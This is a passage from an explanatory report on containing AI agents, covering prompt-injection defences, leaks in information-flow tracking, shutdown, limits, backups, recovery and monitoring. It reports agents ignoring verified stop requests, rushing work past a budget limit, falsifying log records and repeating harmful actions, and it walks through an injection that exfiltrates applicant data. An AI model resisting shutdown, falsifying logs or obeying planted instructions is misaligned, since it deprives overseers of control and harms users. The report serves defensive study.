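Most of the reduction in approvals came from the labels and from hiding text, which FIDES already did. PRUDENTIA's advantage was larger with another model, o4-mini, where it needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8. However, it completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

WASP, the other benchmark, tests agents on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and which of four models the agent used. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent with every model. But WASP's only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, neither of which requires the agent to read what other users wrote. FIDES did about as well as PRUDENTIA, so the results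 are stronger evidence for hiding text than for planning around the policy.

The experiments assume that the person always stops an attack. Endorsement makes this assumption more important, because a person who endorses an email with a planted instruction has approved every later action that depends on trust. Asking the person once instead of ten times should give them more time to read the email, but one mistake then does more damage.

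### Where the tracking can leak

A policy works only if the labels are correct, and Garby and colleagues found ways around CaMeL's tracking. In one, an attacker learns whether a bank balance is above a certain amount. CaMeL marks a value as secret when a step that depends on the balance changes it. The attacker's program changes a value unless the balance is above that amount. If it is, CaMeL still treats the unchanged value as public, and the program can send an email that reveals the answer.

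Another leak comes from the loop that restarts a program after an error. This loop runs outside the interpreter, so CaMeL doesn't track it. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the secret, depending on whether the policy blocks it, and the loop allows more attempts. Twenty such facts are enough to identify one balance among about a million possible ones.

Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the interpreter has no leaks of the first kind. The interpreter keeps the retry loop inside the tracked program and lets the agent do trial runs on invented data before it uses the real account. With its checks on, their agent completed 75% of the banking runs using GPT-5.2. The proof assumes that the labels on incoming data are correct, and they have not yet tested the agent on the rest of AgentDojo.

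Labels can also disappear when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL. A user asked the lead agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email them to an outside address. The lead agent put the summary into its instructions to the third agent, which handled messaging. That agent treated everything from the lead agent as a trusted request, so it sent the summary to both Julie and the attacker.

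The repair is to send instructions and data separately. The lead agent tells the third agent to send "the provided content" to "the recipient", and passes the content under a label that hides it from the planning model. In the researchers' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with the repair. On AssetOpsBench, the repair lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average. The attacks came from a fixed collection, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the results are weak evidence about attackers who adapt.

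### False content that stays within the rules

Someone also has to write the policy, and a strict one can make legitimate tasks impossible. Three of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on it, for example by paying a bill. A rule that untrusted text must never influence a payment forbids this. Garby and colleagues therefore let their agent mark chosen data as trusted in the program it writes before reading anything from outside. Without this option, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

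Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about leaving such decisions to ordinary users. He hopes for well-chosen default policies and a clear way to adjust them. The shop's security team could at least write one policy for all its support agents.

Endorsement also allowed the only attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent, in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent followed its plan exactly. Without endorsement, the system would have blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked payment of the genuine bill.

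False text can steer an agent without containing an instruction. Kim and colleagues list malicious data as a separate kind of attack, in which someone supplies a false value, such as a payment detail, and the agent uses it in a sensitive operation. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, an additional checker struggled to tell fake cookie notices on web pages from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks.

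Labels are no better than the reference monitor at catching the customer who claims £35 for a kettle that arrived undamaged. They correctly record that the claim came from the customer, but the shop would have to ask for a photograph or have the kettle returned to find out whether the claim is true.

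## Can a failure be stopped and undone in time?

If a false claim or a misread task gets past every check, the shop's loss depends on how soon it can stop the agent and how much it can undo. An agent that changes five records a second can do serious damage before a person opens the alert. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore suggests giving automated overseers some authority to interrupt agents.

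### Limits on rate, spending and records

Limiting an agent to, say, two changes a minute gives people more time to respond, but the damage keeps growing until somebody does. A cap on total spending or on the number of records changed limits the damage even if nobody responds.

None of these limits stops a single destructive command. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database with one request, so a limit of one request an hour would have allowed it. A cap on records would have helped only if the hosting provider had counted the records inside the storage volume.

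Limits set for each agent also add up. If each of the shop's 20 agents may pay 50 refunds a day, together they may pay 1,000. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes platform-wide ceilings on the number of sub-agents running at once, their calls to other software and their use of resources.

The software that carries out an agent's actions has to enforce the limit, because the agent may respond badly to a warning. In one test, the model Kimi K3 received a message that its token budget was nearly used up and that it must stop, and it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

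### Suspending an agent that doesn't stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models would stop when told to, by inserting stop requests into recordings of coding work. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Over 63,000 trials, they failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases across the three sets of tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. Some models confirmed the signature and still carried on, saying they had work to finish.

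Stop requests can also be forged. In trials without the signature check, the researchers hid fake requests in files and query results. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, while Claude Fable 5 stopped for one. But Fable 5 also ignored 23% of the genuine requests on the same benchmark when it couldn't check signatures, and none when it could.

The shop can avoid both problems by suspending the agent from outside the model. The scaffolding stops passing on the agent's tool calls, and the reference monitor blocks any that still arrive. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adds that if someone compromises the shutdown mechanism, the default should be to disconnect the agent.

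Suspending an agent doesn't necessarily stop work it has already started. A scheduled task may still run overnight, and a sub-agent may continue without its parent. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends recording every task an agent starts or delegates, in a log that agents can't alter. If the record is incomplete, the shop may have to stop unrelated work as well. Time limits on sub-agents, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends, would eventually shut down any the shop had missed.

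A suspension can be narrower than a full shutdown. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) describes escalating responses: slowing down one tool, pausing the agent, cutting it off from sensitive resources, and finally shutting it down for good. It also calls for a stated limit on how long a halt may take.

### Withdrawing credentials

Revoking a credential instructs services to refuse it, so it works without the agent's cooperation and also against a thief who has copied the credential. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes revocation that cancels every credential derived from the original, including those of sub-agents. Otherwise, someone would have to find and revoke each one separately.

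Revoking an agent's credential can't recall a customer list the agent has already emailed or a payment the bank has already made. Revocation may also take effect late if a service doesn't recheck the credential before it expires. An agent that has found a second credential can use that one instead.

*Law at the Speed of AI* reports NVIDIA's statement that its hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. This is a vendor's claim about one kind of failure. An agent can issue a wrong refund without trying to leave its boundary, so something else would have to detect that error first.

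### Holding actions before they take effect

Staged execution delays the effects of an agent's actions so that they can be checked first. In *Cordon* (Dong, 2026), the agent's reversible changes go into a separate copy of the data, and outgoing messages and payments wait in an outbox. The system examines the whole sequence before releasing anything, so it can catch harmful combinations of permitted steps. Dong reports fewer irreversible failures, with modest delays and few extra approvals.

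*MemTX* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's conclusions. It blocks a refund while the agent's conclusion that the customer is eligible is provisional.

A delay only postpones the harm unless something examines the action in the meantime.

### A refund run with a cap and a hold

Suppose a manufacturer recalls one batch of kettles, and the shop's manager asks the agent to refund the 40 customers who bought them. The agent misreads the request and starts refunding all 1,000 kettle orders, at £35 each. Every refund matches a real order and goes to the right card, so the reference monitor allows it.

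At five refunds a second, the run would take 200 seconds and pay £33,600 to 960 customers who weren't owed anything. But the shop suspends any run after 50 refunds and holds each refund for ten minutes before paying it. The agent reaches the cap in ten seconds. If the recalled orders are evenly spread, 48 of the 50 queued refunds are wrong.

| Controls | Wrong refunds paid | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 960 | £33,600 |
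| Ten-minute hold, but nobody looks | 960 | £33,600 |
| Cap of 50, no hold | 48 | £1,680 |
| Cap and hold, and a person checks refunds one by one | about 29 | about £1,000 |
| Cap and hold, and a program compares each refund with the recall list | 0 | £0 |

The person in the fourth row has time to check only 20 refunds at 30 seconds each, and the other 30 go out unexamined. The shop could prevent this by cancelling any refund that nobody has approved when the ten minutes are up. The person could also take a minute to ask why a job for 40 customers had reached 50, instead of checking refunds one by one.

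Even when the controls work, they delay legitimate refunds. The other 38 customers with recalled kettles have to wait until the manager corrects the request and starts again, and a run of 60 valid refunds would stop before it finished.

The cap also misses slower failures. An agent that pays five wrong refunds a day never reaches it, and one that starts a new run after each suspension could pay another 50 refunds each time. The refund service therefore needs a daily total across all runs and agents.

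### When does a backup restore what was lost?

To undo wrong changes, the shop needs a copy of the earlier data that the agent can't alter. That copy needs its own credential and storage, which the backups at PocketOS lacked.

The shop also has to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice a problem. If it keeps seven days of backups and discovers after 14 days that an agent has been changing addresses, every backup contains some wrong addresses. An older backup would have the right addresses but none of the last fortnight's orders. A history of each record's versions is more useful, because the shop can reverse the agent's changes and keep the other changes.

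*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the principal must already have the authority to write it back, and nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change, which is why a backup can't undo a leak.

In the same experiments, restoring a saved copy erased the work of a person who had edited the file after the agent. Merging the versions kept both sets of changes if they were in different paragraphs, but overlapping edits required a further decision.

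In draft ratings made with AI assistance, Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of 536 tools that agents use in the least recoverable class. When one of the researchers reviewed 148 of the tools, again with AI help, only 75 ratings matched, and most of the others were more pessimistic. An organisation would have to check the ratings against its own systems.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance tell organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency. They recommend classifying actions partly by reversibility, and keeping earlier versions of an agent so that operators can return to one that behaved well. Replacing the agent doesn't repair the records it changed, so an organisation also needs a way to restore those records. After the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organisations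 should be able to review, audit and, where necessary, reverse what an AI system does.

Besides the fail-safe rule that an uncertain agent should stop and consult a person, the agencies recommend "graceful degradation", in which a system keeps some functions when others fail. At the shop, an agent under suspicion could lose its permission to pay refunds but still answer questions about delivery times.

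### Can the agent repair its own failure?

Stopping an agent suddenly may leave a job half done, for example with an order cancelled but no refund paid. Recent tests suggest that having the agent resume can add to the harm.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested what happens when a service carries out an action but its confirmation gets lost. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed about 79% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost and the system retried, they recovered in only 21% of the cases they could otherwise complete. In 58% of all trials, the retry repeated an action that had already been carried out, which in a payment system can mean charging a customer twice.

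The most effective repair was a change to the services. Each request carried an identifier, and a service that received the same identifier again returned the earlier result without repeating the action. When every task had this protection, recovery rose to 97% and duplicates disappeared.

It helped much less when a fault interrupted a job with several steps. On four such jobs, neither plain retries nor identifiers on individual calls led to any recoveries. Checking the system's state before retrying raised the recovery rate to 26%. The researchers used simulated services and caused the faults deliberately, so the results don't show how often agents meet such faults in practice.

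*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied failures that arose naturally in agents' own code. In 143 cases, the code failed after making some of its changes. The agent's attempt to continue did harm in 30 of these cases, and the harm remained at the end of all 30 runs. In 20 of them, the agent repeated a change the code had already made. In the others, it deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the cases came from one simulated shopping application, and many involved older models, so the rate may not apply elsewhere.

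*AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's context and its environment to the same earlier point, while keeping a memory of what went wrong. If the shop restored only its database, the agent's context would still describe refunds that no longer existed. Training may also help. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports better recoveries after training a scoring model on people's preferences about how to repair damage.

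### Halts and limits in financial markets

Stock markets have had to contain fast software for longer than most industries. The US SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistakes, before the orders reach an exchange. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital lost $460 million. European rules in force since 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to limit the price, size and number of their orders, and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once.

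Exchanges also halt trading. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index normally stops the market for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

A halt can work even if it is too short for anyone to investigate. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, an automatic mechanism paused trading in a major stock index future for five seconds. Staff at the SEC and the futures regulator later reported that prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Many individual shares, which the pause didn't cover, continued to fall. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but a shop can't cancel an email its agent has already sent.

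Trading halts can also make a sell-off worse. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt triggered by falls of 5% and 7%. It closed the market early on two of its first four days, and regulators then dropped it. Critics blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt locks them in. After US halts on four days in March 2020, an industry working group concluded that the mechanism had calmed the market as intended. However, the group included the exchanges that run the mechanism, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without the halts.

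How well a pre-trade limit works depends on whether a person can override it. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Citi's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. A warning in an agent's instructions works like the pop-up, and a refusal by the refund service works like the block.

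### Logs that look normal

Someone or something has to notice the failure before any of these responses can begin, unless the agent hits a fixed limit. A thief using a stolen password may stand out by logging in from another country. An agent that oversteps may not stand out, because it uses its own credential, from its usual computer, for actions it has permission to take. The Five Eyes agencies warn that detection tools trained on normal behaviour may also miss an attacker who is using a trusted agent's identity.

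The volume of log entries makes the search harder. If each of the shop's 20 agents acts once every ten seconds around the clock, they produce 172,800 log entries a day. One person would need 240 hours to read one day's entries at five seconds each. The agencies add that agents' logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, and that tools may do some of their work outside the monitored systems.

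The log also has to be accurate, and METR found that agents in OpenAI's tests had falsified some records. The agencies recommend isolating agents in environments where they can't write to the logs. An agent that could add entries but not delete them could still hide evidence among false ones. The shop's reference monitor and refund service should record each request themselves and send the records to storage that the agents have no credential for.

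A protected log shows that an agent refunded order 4,127 at 10:02, but the shop must compare the refund with the recall list to find out whether the customer's kettle was in the recalled batch.

### Monitors that keep pace

A program can make that comparison for every refund. For less definite questions, a second model can read the log as it grows. Such monitors can outperform people. Anthropic's classifier, for example, blocked many more dangerous commands than human testers did.

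Automated monitors still make mistakes, and some look for too few kinds of harm. Trofimov and Novikov tested a simple rule that raised an alarm when an agent repeated a call after a failure. The alarm was right 91% of the time and caught 75% of the duplicated effects, but it caught only 41% of all harm, because some harm, such as a first-time deletion, doesn't involve a repeated call. They recommend comparing the state of the system with what the task required. Even this kind of check can miss errors, and they cite a study in which the scorer of a customer-service benchmark accepted a duplicated refund.

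A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may also excuse the agent's mistakes, as METR's AI reviewers sometimes did. The Five Eyes agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. At the shop, one of these could simply count refunds, a check that a letter's wording can't manipulate.

False alarms matter more when an alarm suspends something. Suppose the shop's agents handle 600 tasks a day, three of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises about nine alarms a day, six of them false. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, someone spends an hour and a half a day on them. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, there would be about 33 alarms a day, which would take five and a half hours.

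The false alarm rate that matters is the rate per task. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of actions and a task takes 50 actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996^50, or about 18%, assuming the errors are independent. A shop that ran 600 such tasks a day and suspended a task at every alarm would wrongly interrupt more than 100 of them.

The amount of work each alarm stops therefore matters as much as how often the monitor is wrong. If nine alarms a day each pause one ticket for ten minutes, nine customers wait, but if each alarm pauses all 20 agents, the whole support desk is down for an hour and a half. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends procedures for safely resuming work after an unwarranted interruption. At the shop, that would mean checking which refunds had already gone out before letting the agent continue.
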